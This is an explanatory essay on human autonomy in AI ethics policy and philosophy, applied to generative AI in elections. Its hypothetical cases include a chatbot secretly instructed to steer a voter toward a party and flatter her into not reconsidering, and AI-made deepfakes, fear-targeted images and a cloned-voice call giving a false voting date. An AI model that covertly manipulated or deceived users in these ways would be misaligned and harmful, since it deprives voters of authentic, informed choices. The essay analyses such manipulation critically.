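# Human autonomy as a principle for AI systems, and the test of generative AI in elections

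## The principle of human autonomy and where it appears in AI policy

Human autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some important sense their own. Respect for autonomy is one of the four standard principles of medical ethics and the basis for the rule that patients must agree to treatment. Since about 2017, governments, expert groups and research institutes have applied the principle to artificial intelligence (AI), and it now appears in many of the field's best-known codes. Elections test the principle directly because AI systems can argue with voters about candidates, fabricate recordings of speeches, and answer questions about when and where to vote. In each case, one can ask whether the resulting vote is still the voter's own.

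### Authenticity and agency

Autonomy has two parts, which can fail separately. The philosopher Carina Prunkl calls them authenticity and agency in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023). Authenticity is internal and means that the beliefs, values and motives behind a choice are the person's own and do not come from manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency is external and means that the person has real options and can carry out the choice.

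Suppose a voter abandons a candidate after hearing a recording in which the candidate admits to taking bribes, but a rival's volunteer made the recording with AI. The voter still has agency, since they freely cast a valid vote from a full ballot, but the choice is not authentic because it rests on a forgery. Now suppose another voter, who has settled on a candidate after following the campaign for months, asks a chatbot for the registration deadline. The chatbot gives a date that is a week too late, and the voter cannot vote. This voter's opinions are still their own, but they have lost agency because they cannot act on them.

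Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief a person's own. Most political opinions start with a parent, a friend or a newspaper, so outside influence alone can hardly stop a belief from being one's own.

Prunkl's two parts may also be too few. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, build a model with five: the capacity for self-determination, the duties this capacity places on others, the respect others actually show, self-respect, and the exercise of the capacity. They treat money, law, culture and information as preconditions. Their model deals better with a citizen who could judge the candidates well but always copies someone else's choice. Prunkl's two parts are enough for most questions about voting, and they are practical because one can usually tell which part a case belongs to.

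Laitinen and Sahlgren also distinguish two senses of "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous when it runs without outside control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Human autonomy includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Policy texts use the word in both senses, sometimes within a page of each other.

### Why democracy relies on autonomous voters

An election gives the winner authority because the votes add up citizens' own judgements or preferences. If one party could control the judgements of enough citizens, the count might still be accurate, but it would mostly measure that party's skill at controlling them. Agency also matters because the judgement of a citizen who cannot vote is not counted.

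Prunkl calls autonomy a prerequisite of liberal democracy. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), a panel that advises the European Commission, said in its statement on AI and robotics that a right to self-determination by democratic means is central to dignity and autonomy. It warned against technologies that both "inhibit or influence political decision making" and infringe free expression or the right to receive information. The second condition is needed because campaign leaflets also influence political decisions. But it leaves a gap, because a chatbot can change a voter's mind without infringing anyone's freedom of expression.

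Democracy also needs persuasion, so the principle cannot forbid all attempts to influence voters. It has to distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning without forcing them. People disagree about exactly where manipulation begins.

### The wording in four policy texts

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Most of the 23 principles are a sentence long, and the word "autonomous" is used only for machines. Principle 16 comes closest to a principle of human autonomy: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, a commentary for the institute, Conn (2017) pointed out that most people happily let a map application choose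 their route and asked whether they would let a car choose their destination. The electoral equivalent would be letting a chatbot find the polling station and letting it pick the candidate. Principle 17 is more directly relevant to elections. Under it, control of highly advanced AI should "respect and improve, rather than subvert, the social and civic processes" on which society depends.

A committee led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac drew up the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). According to the declaration's website, more than 500 citizens, experts and other participants took part in about 15 workshops. Respect for autonomy is the second of its ten principles and has six clauses, the fullest treatment of the four. Under these clauses, AI systems must let people pursue their own idea of a life worth living, and developers must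 not build them "to spread untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda". Developers must also avoid imitating human features, such as a voice, in ways that could lead people to mistake a machine for a person.

Some of the declaration's autonomy-related clauses that matter most for elections appear outside its autonomy principle. The privacy principle bans profiling people's preferences in order to influence them without their consent. It also bans imitating someone's appearance or voice to manipulate others, which fairly describes a malicious deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video showing a real person saying or doing what they did not). Under the democratic participation principle, chatbot users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a machine or a person.

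An expert group set up by the European Commission published the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft. As Prunkl notes, respect for autonomy is the first of the group's four ethical principles, and it entails that AI systems engage in no "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The word "unjustified" allows for the possibility that some manipulation is justified. The guidelines also contain seven practical requirements. The first, "human agency and oversight", shifts the emphasis to helping people make informed decisions and ensuring that they can supervise AI systems.

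The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The 2019 wording lists autonomy as a value alongside freedom and dignity, with a "capacity for human determination" as the accompanying safeguard. The recommendation defines five terms but not autonomy, although its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which refers to the machine's autonomy.

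In May 2024 the OECD revised the text, partly in response to generative AI. The list now includes "autonomy of individuals", and "human agency and oversight" has replaced the phrase about determination. A new sentence in the same clause calls for action on "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", while respecting freedom of expression. None of the four texts is binding law.

### Different protections under one name

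Prunkl argues that documents like these appear to agree because they all use the word "autonomy". Some leave it undefined, and the rest attach different protections to it. The European Commission's expert group wrote about manipulation. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wrote that autonomy translates into human responsibility and therefore "control over and knowledge about" autonomous systems. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) relate autonomy to decision-making power. They argue that people hand some of this power to machines whenever they use AI, and should remain able to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

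Floridi and Cowls compared six sets of principles, 47 in all, to look for agreement. They found the overlap impressive and counted autonomy as explicitly stated in four of the six. The overlap on autonomy is weaker on closer reading. One of the four is the Asilomar text, for which they rely on the sentence about delegating decisions. Another is a report by a British House of Lords committee, from which they quote a sentence that would deny AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". That sentence limits what machines may do, and a system could stay within the limit while leaving people very little to decide.

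The differences have consequences for elections, because each protection covers cases that another misses.

| What the principle protects | Whose reading | An election case it covers | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from manipulation | European Commission | A forged recording, made to turn voters against a candidate | A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline by mistake |
| Control over and knowledge about AI systems | European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies | A chatbot that voters take for a person | A chatbot that is open about being a machine and misleads anyway |
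| Human decision-making power | Floridi and Cowls | Software that fills in a voter's ballot and allows no correction | A voter who decides alone, on false information |

Prunkl proposes two questions, one about authenticity and one about agency. The first is whether the use of an AI system leads to an "unwarranted distortion" of a person's beliefs, motivations or decisions. The second is whether it limits basic liberties or opportunities, or stops people carrying out decisions that matter to their lives. To answer them, somebody must first settle which influences are permissible and which options a person must have to count as free. For voting, the agency question is easier, since hardly anyone disputes that citizens should be able to register and cast a ballot. The argument about persuasion will be over which distortions are "unwarranted".

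Loose wording has some merit. The Montréal Declaration calls its principles "general and abstract" and is presented as open to revision, and a text that needs the agreement of many governments could hardly take sides in a philosophical dispute. More detailed tools have followed. The European expert group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, and Obvia (2025), a research network in Quebec, published a guide that turns the Montréal principles into questions for people who build AI systems. On working conditions, for instance, developers can answer on a scale that starts at "a lot". Such questions can prompt developers to think about autonomy, but developers still have to decide what counts as harming it.

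The terminology is still unsettled. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, treats "influence and manipulation" as a malicious use of AI and "risks to human autonomy" as a separate, systemic risk. Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, had earlier classed manipulation as a threat to autonomy. The division makes sense for sorting risks by cause, but a reader interested in voters needs both parts.

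### Generative models and three routes to a vote

The principles date from 2017 to 2019, when the usual worry was about systems that select content and target advertisements. Prunkl's electoral example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that tried to use personal data to manipulate voters. Generative models, which are AI systems that make new text, images, audio or video, add the ability to produce the content. A language model is a generative model that learns from a large body of text to write and converse, and a chatbot is a product built on a language model.

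After initial training, developers put a model through further training, called post-training, which shapes how it behaves, such as what it declines to do or how hard it presses a point. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from post-training. A chatbot's operator can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. One operator may instruct a model to stay neutral between candidates while another instructs the same model to favour one of them, and a voter may not notice the difference.

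Generative AI may affect a vote by three routes.

1. It can argue with voters. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes, at any hour and with very many people at once. Whether this respects authenticity depends on how the chatbot does it, because sound arguments may leave a voter better able to judge.
2. It can deceive voters with false content, such as a deepfake of a candidate. The damage is mainly to authenticity, though a fake announcement that polling stations have closed would attack agency.
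3. It can advise voters who ask. Good advice supports both sides of autonomy. Bad advice can cost someone their vote, and Prunkl adds a slower danger, that people who routinely hand decisions to AI may lose the competence to make them.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had already asked in 2018 whether there should be limits to what an AI system may suggest to a person.

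### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people, and a computer assigns each of them by chance to one of two groups. People in the treatment group talk with a chatbot that argues for a candidate. People in the control group talk with a chatbot about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the candidate from 0 to 100. Since chance alone formed the groups, they should be alike on average in age, party, news habits and everything else, including things that nobody measured. The estimate is then a subtraction:

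effect = average rating in the treatment group − average rating in the control group

Comparing the same people before and after a conversation, with no control group, would be weaker, because other events might have changed their minds in the meantime.

This design can establish that a conversation moved opinion, but further evidence is needed to establish that the conversation was manipulative. Prunkl argues more generally that one has to find out whether users endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect on them, not just watch how they behave.

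Researchers often report effects in percentage points (pp), a term they use in two ways. It can mean the difference between two percentages, so if 42% of the control group and 45% of the treatment group intend to vote for the candidate, the effect is 3 pp. It can also mean movement on a scale from 0 to 100, as when the average rating goes from 50 to 53. A three-point rise in the average rating doesn't show how many votes changed, because it could come from everybody rating the candidate slightly higher without changing their vote, or from a few people changing their minds completely.

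Other studies use answer scales of different lengths, so researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of people's answers. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, a rise of 3 points is 3/25, or 0.12 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would put the middle person in the treatment group at about the 55th percentile of the control group.

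The size of an estimate also has to be read together with its margin of error. With an SD of 25 and 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% margin is about 2.2 points either way, so the interval around an estimate of 3 points would exclude zero. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 7 points, and the same estimate could easily be due to chance.

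## Philosophical accounts of what makes a choice a person's own

Suppose Maria has planned for months to vote for a candidate who promises to cut taxes. One evening she talks about the election with a chatbot for an hour. By the end she cares more about hospital waiting times than about tax, and she later votes for the rival, who has promised more money for hospitals. A week after voting, she thinks it over and approves of the change.

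Philosophers would disagree about whether that vote was Maria's own. Some would look only at her attitude to her new motive. Others would ask how she acquired it, or who had power over her while she decided. The story leaves out who ran the chatbot and what instructions they gave it, and much of the disagreement is about whether those facts matter.

### The abilities a voter needs

Almost every account requires some basic abilities, which philosophers call competency conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception among them. The philosopher John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, adds "access to minimally accurate information".

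Grisso and Appelbaum's well-known 1998 model of decision-making capacity has four abilities. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, describe them as expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what the decision means, and reasoning consistently. Maria can express a choice. But if the chatbot gave her invented waiting times, her understanding of the facts suffered, even if she reasoned consistently. And if she was tired of politics and accepted everything it told her, she hardly reasoned at all. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues call this passive over-reliance.

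Most philosophers deliberately set a low standard for autonomy. Uma Narayan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or "literal outright coercion". Maria's choice easily meets this standard. A more demanding test would give the state more excuses to interfere with people's choices, which Narayan wants to prevent.

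Christman, who also wrote the encyclopedia's general entry, separates basic autonomy from an ideal that few people reach. Most adults must count as having basic autonomy, because equal political standing depends on it. Maria's vote should therefore count, whatever the chatbot did to her. We can still ask whether this particular choice was her own, since a smoker can run their own life in general and still have no control over their smoking.

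### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in a 1971 paper on free will. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever desire produces action. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when they also want that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act.

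Frankfurt's central example is an addict who takes a drug while wanting to act on a different desire. In passages quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, he argues that this addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". A "wanton" also has conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on.

Maria voted out of concern for hospitals, and she wants that concern to move her. On Frankfurt's account the vote is therefore hers, regardless of the chatbot's instructions. It would not be hers if the conversation had left her with a fear of crime that decided her vote when she didn't want it to, because she would then be like the addict.

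If "endorsing" the concern means only admitting that it is part of her, Maria has done no more than an addict who admits to a craving. But if it means fully approving of the concern, the test excludes many motives that are plainly people's own, because hardly anyone approves of everything about themselves. Frankfurt's later work leans towards the second, more demanding reading. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's emphasis moved over 25 years towards whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of their higher-order attitudes and not others.

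Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also required people to identify with what motivates them, but he restricted how they could come to do so. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his later requirement that nothing influence the process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin called this condition procedural independence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists the influences he wanted to exclude in his 1988 book: psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

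Dworkin therefore couldn't judge Maria's case from her approval alone. He would also have to know whether anything in the conversation had interfered with her later reflection. His condition is hard to apply because it depends mostly on the meanings of "manipulation" and "unacceptable," which somebody has to define.

### If manipulation also produced the approval

Suppose a party ran the chatbot and instructed it to make Maria care about hospitals, then congratulate her on thinking for herself so that she would feel good about the change. The party would be partly responsible for her approval a week later, so it seems odd to treat that approval as evidence that the vote was hers.

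Philosophers usually illustrate the point with a hypnotist who implants both a desire and the approval of that desire. If Maria's approval needs checking, she could check it with a third-order judgement, but that judgement could be tainted too and would need checking in turn, which leads to an infinite regress.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates two kinds of reply. Frankfurt's is structural. Wholehearted commitment is supposed to stop the regress because a person who has it sees no need for another check. This doesn't help much with the hypnotist, who could implant wholeheartedness too. Dworkin and Christman instead put conditions on the process by which a person comes to have a commitment, and Christman's conditions cover the most of the person's history.

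Christman holds that a trait isn't a person's own if learning how it developed would make them disown it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would now reject that devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. But a person can dislike how a trait developed without disowning it, as when someone thinks their upbringing was too strict but still accepts the character it gave them.

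His 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, turns this into five conditions, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes in full. With Maria's concern for hospitals as the trait, they come to this:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the concern.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. The test imagines that she reflects on it at length, in varied conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose.
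4. After that reflection she would not be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no acceptable place in her life story.
5. Nothing distorts the imagined reflection.

Strictly, the conditions apply to "basic organizing values and commitments", so they fit Maria's concern for public hospitals better than they fit one vote.

Her approval a week later doesn't settle the matter, since she gave it without knowing about the party. Someone would have to tell her who paid for the chatbot, what its instructions were and which arguments it left out. If she then says she would rather have heard about hospitals from a nurse but does care about them now, the concern is hers. It isn't hers if she feels used and wants to be rid of it, however sincere her earlier approval was.

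This is a clear improvement on endorsement, because the verdict now depends on facts that the party hid. It is still open to several objections:

- **Mild unease passes.** Quante argues that the test excludes only deep alienation. A Maria who felt somewhat uncomfortable about her new concern would still count as autonomous. Christman can reply that some inner conflict is normal, and that a stricter test would disqualify most people.
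- **The reflection is hypothetical.** The reviewer of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people could pass without ever having examined their lives. The reviewer also asks why others should defer to someone's account of their own values if they have never thought about them.
- **Some influences survive full knowledge.** Paul Benson's example is a successful student who feels worthless because she doesn't have "the right look". Fashion norms are so ingrained in her that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched them take hold.

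Benson's objection is the most serious of the three for AI, and Christman's fifth condition only partly answers it. In his earlier essay, Christman rules out factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result", such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves no room for questions. If an hour with a chatbot makes a voter 5% more likely to approve of her new opinion, it does not guarantee that result, so it falls outside the condition as he words it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the chatbot would also cover a good deal of ordinary campaigning.

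On the other hand, Maria is much better placed than Benson's student. After one conversation she still has the friends, memories and other values she had the day before, and she can judge the new concern by them. Someone who had discussed politics with the same chatbot every day since the age of 12 would have less to judge it by.

Reflection can also do harm. Frankfurt (2005) warns that examining ourselves impairs "our capacity for untroubled spontaneity". Christman compares self-examination to a spouse announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the marriage, which does damage even if she has decided to stay. A chatbot that kept asking a loyal party member to justify that loyalty might weaken it without arguing against the party.

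### Adaptive preferences

Jon Elster described how people can lose their own preferences without being manipulated. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides it never wanted them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. Unlike learning, this change of mind happens unconsciously, "behind the back" of the person, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

In a variation on Maria's story, she originally liked a third candidate, but the chatbot discussed only the two front runners, and after an hour she had come to believe that the third was never any good. She lost her preference without deciding to give it up. If she had instead chosen between the front runners because she thought her candidate couldn't win, that would have been tactical voting, a conscious decision that doesn't threaten autonomy. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe a related risk, that users come to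 believe a system's output covers all the available options.

Maria would approve of this change too, so Frankfurt's test doesn't detect it. Christman's might, if Maria would be annoyed to learn how the third candidate had dropped out of her thinking. But philosophers disagree about whether adaptive preferences always lack autonomy. Marilyn Friedman argues that even a woman who stays in an abusive marriage may be acting on what she cares about most, though less autonomously than someone who rejects such norms altogether.

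### Values, standing and power

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman set no limits on what an autonomous person may want. Philosophers call such accounts procedural. Substantive accounts deny that following the right procedure, such as reflecting on a desire and endorsing it, is enough for autonomy. Thomas Hill describes a wife who defers to her husband in everything and is content to do so. On a strong substantive account, a preference for subservience like hers can't be autonomous, however carefully she has reflected on it.

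Maria's choice to put hospitals before tax cuts violates no such limit, so it counts as autonomous, but a woman's vote to abolish women's suffrage after a chatbot persuaded her would not. That second verdict is dangerous in an election, though many people will find it attractive, because somebody would have to list the votes that no one could cast autonomously. Procedural accounts avoid this problem by separating whether people rule themselves from whether they do it well.

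In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Marina Oshana (1998) argues that autonomy requires certain social relations, and she objects to any account that considers only what goes on in a person's head. In her later work, she judges autonomy by whether people actually have power and authority over the choices that direct their lives. A feudal serf lacks this power even if the lord is kind and the serf is content.

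Maria could close the window at any time and read something else, so one conversation leaves her power over her vote intact. That would change if one company's chatbot were the only practical source of political information in her country. Its users would then depend on the company's goodwill, much as the serf depends on the lord's, even if the company never slanted an answer. Oshana's account is the only one so far that treats that dependence as a loss of autonomy in itself.

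Catriona Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, identifies three dimensions of autonomy: self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. The first two roughly match agency and authenticity. A person has self-authorisation when she regards herself as "able, and authorized, to speak for herself" (Mackenzie, 2008). Mackenzie argues that people can sustain this attitude only if others recognise that authority.

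Benson describes a doctor who treats his excitable wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical science behind him, so she stops trusting her own judgement, although her reasoning is as good as before. A chatbot that answered Maria's doubts with a condescending show of expertise could have a similar, smaller effect. If she voted for the hospital candidate because she had come to think that people like her shouldn't have opinions on public spending, she would fail Mackenzie's test even if every fact it gave her was correct. If she could still defend her choice in her own words when her sister challenged it, she would probably pass.

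The main evidence for accounts of this kind is intuition about cases, and it is weaker than it looks. Khader (2020) points out that feminist philosophers react to the same cases in opposite ways. Some think a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission can be autonomous, while others think any theory that implies this must be wrong.

### Options and independence

Joseph Raz set out three conditions for personal autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises them as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

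Wall's *Autonomy and Options* explains why the mental abilities are not sufficient. A person could have an excellent psychology by any standard and still be subject to the will of a manipulator who steers how they use it. Mental abilities and independence together are not sufficient either. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit by bad luck. Nobody controls him, but he has nothing worth choosing between, so he can't live on his own terms.

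Maria had options, because the ballot offered at least two serious candidates and she could have voted for any of them. Her independence is less certain. She was not independent if the party was secretly steering her, but she probably was if the chatbot had no instructions to favour anyone, or if it argued openly for a candidate with reasons she could check.

Raz and Christman can therefore disagree about the same woman. Suppose Maria learns about the party's instructions and doesn't mind. Her concern for hospitals is then her own by Christman's test. By Raz's independence condition, the party still subjected her to its will that evening, even if she accepts it now. Both verdicts seem right, since Christman's test concerns her present motive and Raz's condition concerns how the party treated her.

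### If everyone is influenced, why single out AI?

Outside influences also shaped Maria's old views. Perhaps her father complained about taxes at dinner for 20 years, and she read the same complaints in her newspaper. If outside influence made a choice inauthentic, her original plan would be no more her own than her final vote.

None of these accounts implies that a chatbot takes away autonomy simply by changing a person's mind, though the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks so. Relational philosophers even argue that autonomy depends on influence, because people learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends. The conversation may also have been the first time Maria examined her father's opinions. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that for Kant, blind obedience to tradition was itself a failure of autonomy.

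So if AI is a special problem, it must be because AI has some feature to a greater degree than other influences do. Two features are good candidates.

The history of a chatbot's influence is hard to find out. Maria knows her father well enough to discount what he says about tax, but she can't see a chatbot's system prompt, and nobody may be able to tell her exactly how post-training affected its answers. Christman's test requires an adequate description of how a motive arose, and there may not be one for a motive that a chatbot influenced. A newspaper with a secret owner is also hard to judge, and a chatbot with published instructions might be easier to judge than that newspaper.

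The other is concentration. Fathers, friends and newspapers pull voters in different directions, while one operator could push millions of people the same way through conversations no outsider sees. This concerns power over an electorate, so it fits Oshana's account much better than Frankfurt's. Concentration would not change the verdict on Maria alone, and it would be less worrying if voters used many chatbots with different leanings.

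Both are differences of degree that depend on how a company runs its system, and neither justifies treating every chatbot conversation as suspect.

### What each account would require of an AI system

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems can't literally respect anyone, because they are not moral agents and have no duties. Norms still apply to how such systems ought to be, and the people who design and use the systems have the duty to meet those norms. The accounts of what makes a choice a person's own give different norms for a chatbot that discusses elections.

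| Account | Condition on the chatbot | How Maria's chatbot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Competency | It gives accurate information and leaves users able to reason about it | It invents hospital waiting times |
| Frankfurt's endorsement | It doesn't move people by motives they wish they didn't have | It plays on a fear that she would rather not act on |
| Dworkin's procedural independence | It doesn't interfere with how people assess their motives | It praises her for thinking for herself so that she won't reconsider |
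| Christman's history | It changes people's values only in ways they would accept if they knew how it was done | It hides instructions that would make her disown the change |
| Strong substantive accounts | It doesn't encourage people to want their own subservience | It persuades her that women shouldn't vote |
| Oshana's social relations | It doesn't leave people dependent on its operator | It becomes her only practical source of political news |
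| Mackenzie's self-authorisation | It treats people as entitled to their own judgement | It talks down to her until she defers |
| Raz's options and independence | It keeps real alternatives in view and doesn't subject users to someone else's will | It leaves out a candidate, or steers her secretly for a party |

A developer could meet most of these conditions at once, but the substantive one conflicts with the procedural ones. A chatbot that discouraged voters from holding subservient values would take a side on what people should want, and its operator would have to decide which values count as subservient.

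The conditions also differ in how easily researchers could check them. To check Frankfurt's, researchers could ask voters some time later whether they approve of what moved them. To check Christman's, they would have to show voters the chatbot's instructions before asking whether they still stand by the change. Oshana's depends on who controls the sources of information and what other sources people can use, so researchers can't check it by questioning individual voters.

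## Philosophical accounts of when influence is manipulation

Dworkin's account of autonomy rules out choices that come from manipulation, and Raz's requires that a person not be subject to a manipulator's will. Both accounts depend on a definition of manipulation, but philosophers haven't agreed on one. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, first describes it as a way of getting someone to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats also fit that description, so most definitions first distinguish manipulation from both.

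### Between rational persuasion and coercion

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate the difference between persuasion, coercion and manipulation with a manager at a car dealership who wants her staff to work later. She could argue that shoppers stay out late in summer, so there are more commissions to earn, or she could offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because the staff can think it over and refuse. If she threatened to fire anyone who didn't stay late, she might leave them no acceptable alternative, which would be coercion. If she made the same threat but had no authority to fire anyone, she would be manipulating them.

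A coerced person still reasons normally. Someone who stays late to keep their job knows why they stayed. The bluffing manager interferes with her staff's reasoning, so they misunderstand their own situation. Raz similarly held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Coercion therefore mostly undermines agency, while manipulation mostly undermines authenticity.

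A lot of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is harmless, so defining manipulation as everything between the two seems too broad. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised 2026), gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A smart suit is poor evidence of what someone is like from day to day, so wearing one isn't rational persuasion. It doesn't force anyone to do anything either, but calling it manipulation seems odd.

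Many people say that manipulation "bypasses reason". Read literally, this describes little besides hypnosis and leaves out guilt trips, whose targets may think very hard about what to do. A looser reading includes every appeal to emotion, even a shocking picture in a campaign against texting while driving.

### Four messages to one voter

Ruth can't decide between the mayor and a challenger. She has been anxious since a burglary last year and often mentions it on a neighbourhood forum. The challenger's campaign uses generative AI to write to voters, and it could send her any of these messages:

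1. A balanced argument. The campaign explains the challenger's plan to hire 40 police officers, what it would cost, and why the mayor would rather spend the money on street lighting.
2. True but one-sided facts. Burglaries in the city rose by 12% last year. The message leaves out that they had halved over the previous four years.
3. A frightening message. The campaign's software finds Ruth's forum posts and, at eleven at night, sends her a realistic picture of a man forcing open a back door, with the challenger's name underneath.
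4. A cloned voice. Ruth gets a call in the voice of the city's election chief, saying that voting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday. It hasn't. The campaign expects most undecided voters in her area to choose the mayor, so it wants them to stay at home.

Few people would object to the first message, and hardly anyone would defend the fourth. The second and third are harder to judge, and the reasons for condemning or excusing them depend on which of the rival definitions is used.

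### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions they can usually rely on.

The second half of the definition answers an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked what exactly has to be disclosed, and whether a government must, for example, explain the psychology behind the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues say it need not, because smokers can roughly tell why the pictures are there and how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print them so that smokers would take up drinking, the same pictures would be manipulative.

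Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, and they often choose their targets individually. On this account, manipulation doesn't strictly require either, though targeting makes it more worrying. It doesn't require false content either. Minnesota once told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, to get the others to pay. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because the purpose may have been hidden.

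Ruth's first message isn't manipulative on this definition if it openly comes from the campaign. Neither is the second, since she can safely assume that campaigns pick the facts that suit them. The same facts would be manipulative if they came from a chatbot she believed to be neutral, because she couldn't make that assumption about it.

The third message is manipulative even with the challenger's name on it. Ruth can see that the picture is frightening, but she doesn't know that software chose it for her because of her posts. Susser and colleagues also consider Cambridge Analytica's advertisements manipulative, because they doubt that voters knew the advertisements were tailored to them. Christopher Wylie, the company's co-founder, said it had targeted people's "inner demons". The fourth message hides almost everything from Ruth.

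The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. This looks like manipulation even though he hides nothing.

Susser and colleagues reply that it isn't manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. The reply is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that the frightening message Ruth received would stop being manipulation if it began, "We are sending you this because you posted about your burglary", even if it frightened her just as much.

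Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her emotionally, yet still comes away more resentful of the left. Klenk also objects that hidden-influence accounts make manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. On these accounts, a voter who sees through a trick has not been manipulated, which suggests that voters who don't see through it are partly to blame. Governments might then prefer educating voters to restraining campaigns.

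This second objection is easier to answer, though Janice's case remains a problem. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to succeed, but they also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A campaign that makes 10,000 cloned-voice calls engages in such a practice even if Ruth checks her polling card and votes on Tuesday. A regulator could therefore act without proving that the calls manipulated anyone.

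### Faulty mental states

In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under these ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A guilt trip counts as manipulation if it produces more guilt than the situation deserves, whether or not the target notices.

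The difficulty is deciding whose ideals to use. Noggle used the influencer's. In Barnhill's story, Janice's father sincerely thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by Noggle's standard he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill prefers an objective standard that refers to the target's own interests, which would probably count what he does as manipulation.

Whether Ruth's second message is manipulation depends on the same question. The message makes her pay too much attention to a single year. A campaign manager who knows that the longer fall matters more is manipulating her, but one who sincerely believes that only last year counts is not, at least by Noggle's standard. Whether the third message is manipulation depends on how much danger Ruth is in. If burglars have broken into four houses on her street this month, strong fear may be appropriate, and it makes no difference that the campaign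 secretly picked her out. The fourth message is manipulation because it gives her a false belief.

Susser and colleagues argue that this definition counts the wrong cases as manipulation. In one example, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends openly put the best ones in front of you. They give you a desire you have good reason not to have, but you know what they are doing and the choice is yours. In another, friends who want you to drink less secretly arrange for you to come across articles on how fattening alcohol is. You make a better decision, but you would feel manipulated if you found out.

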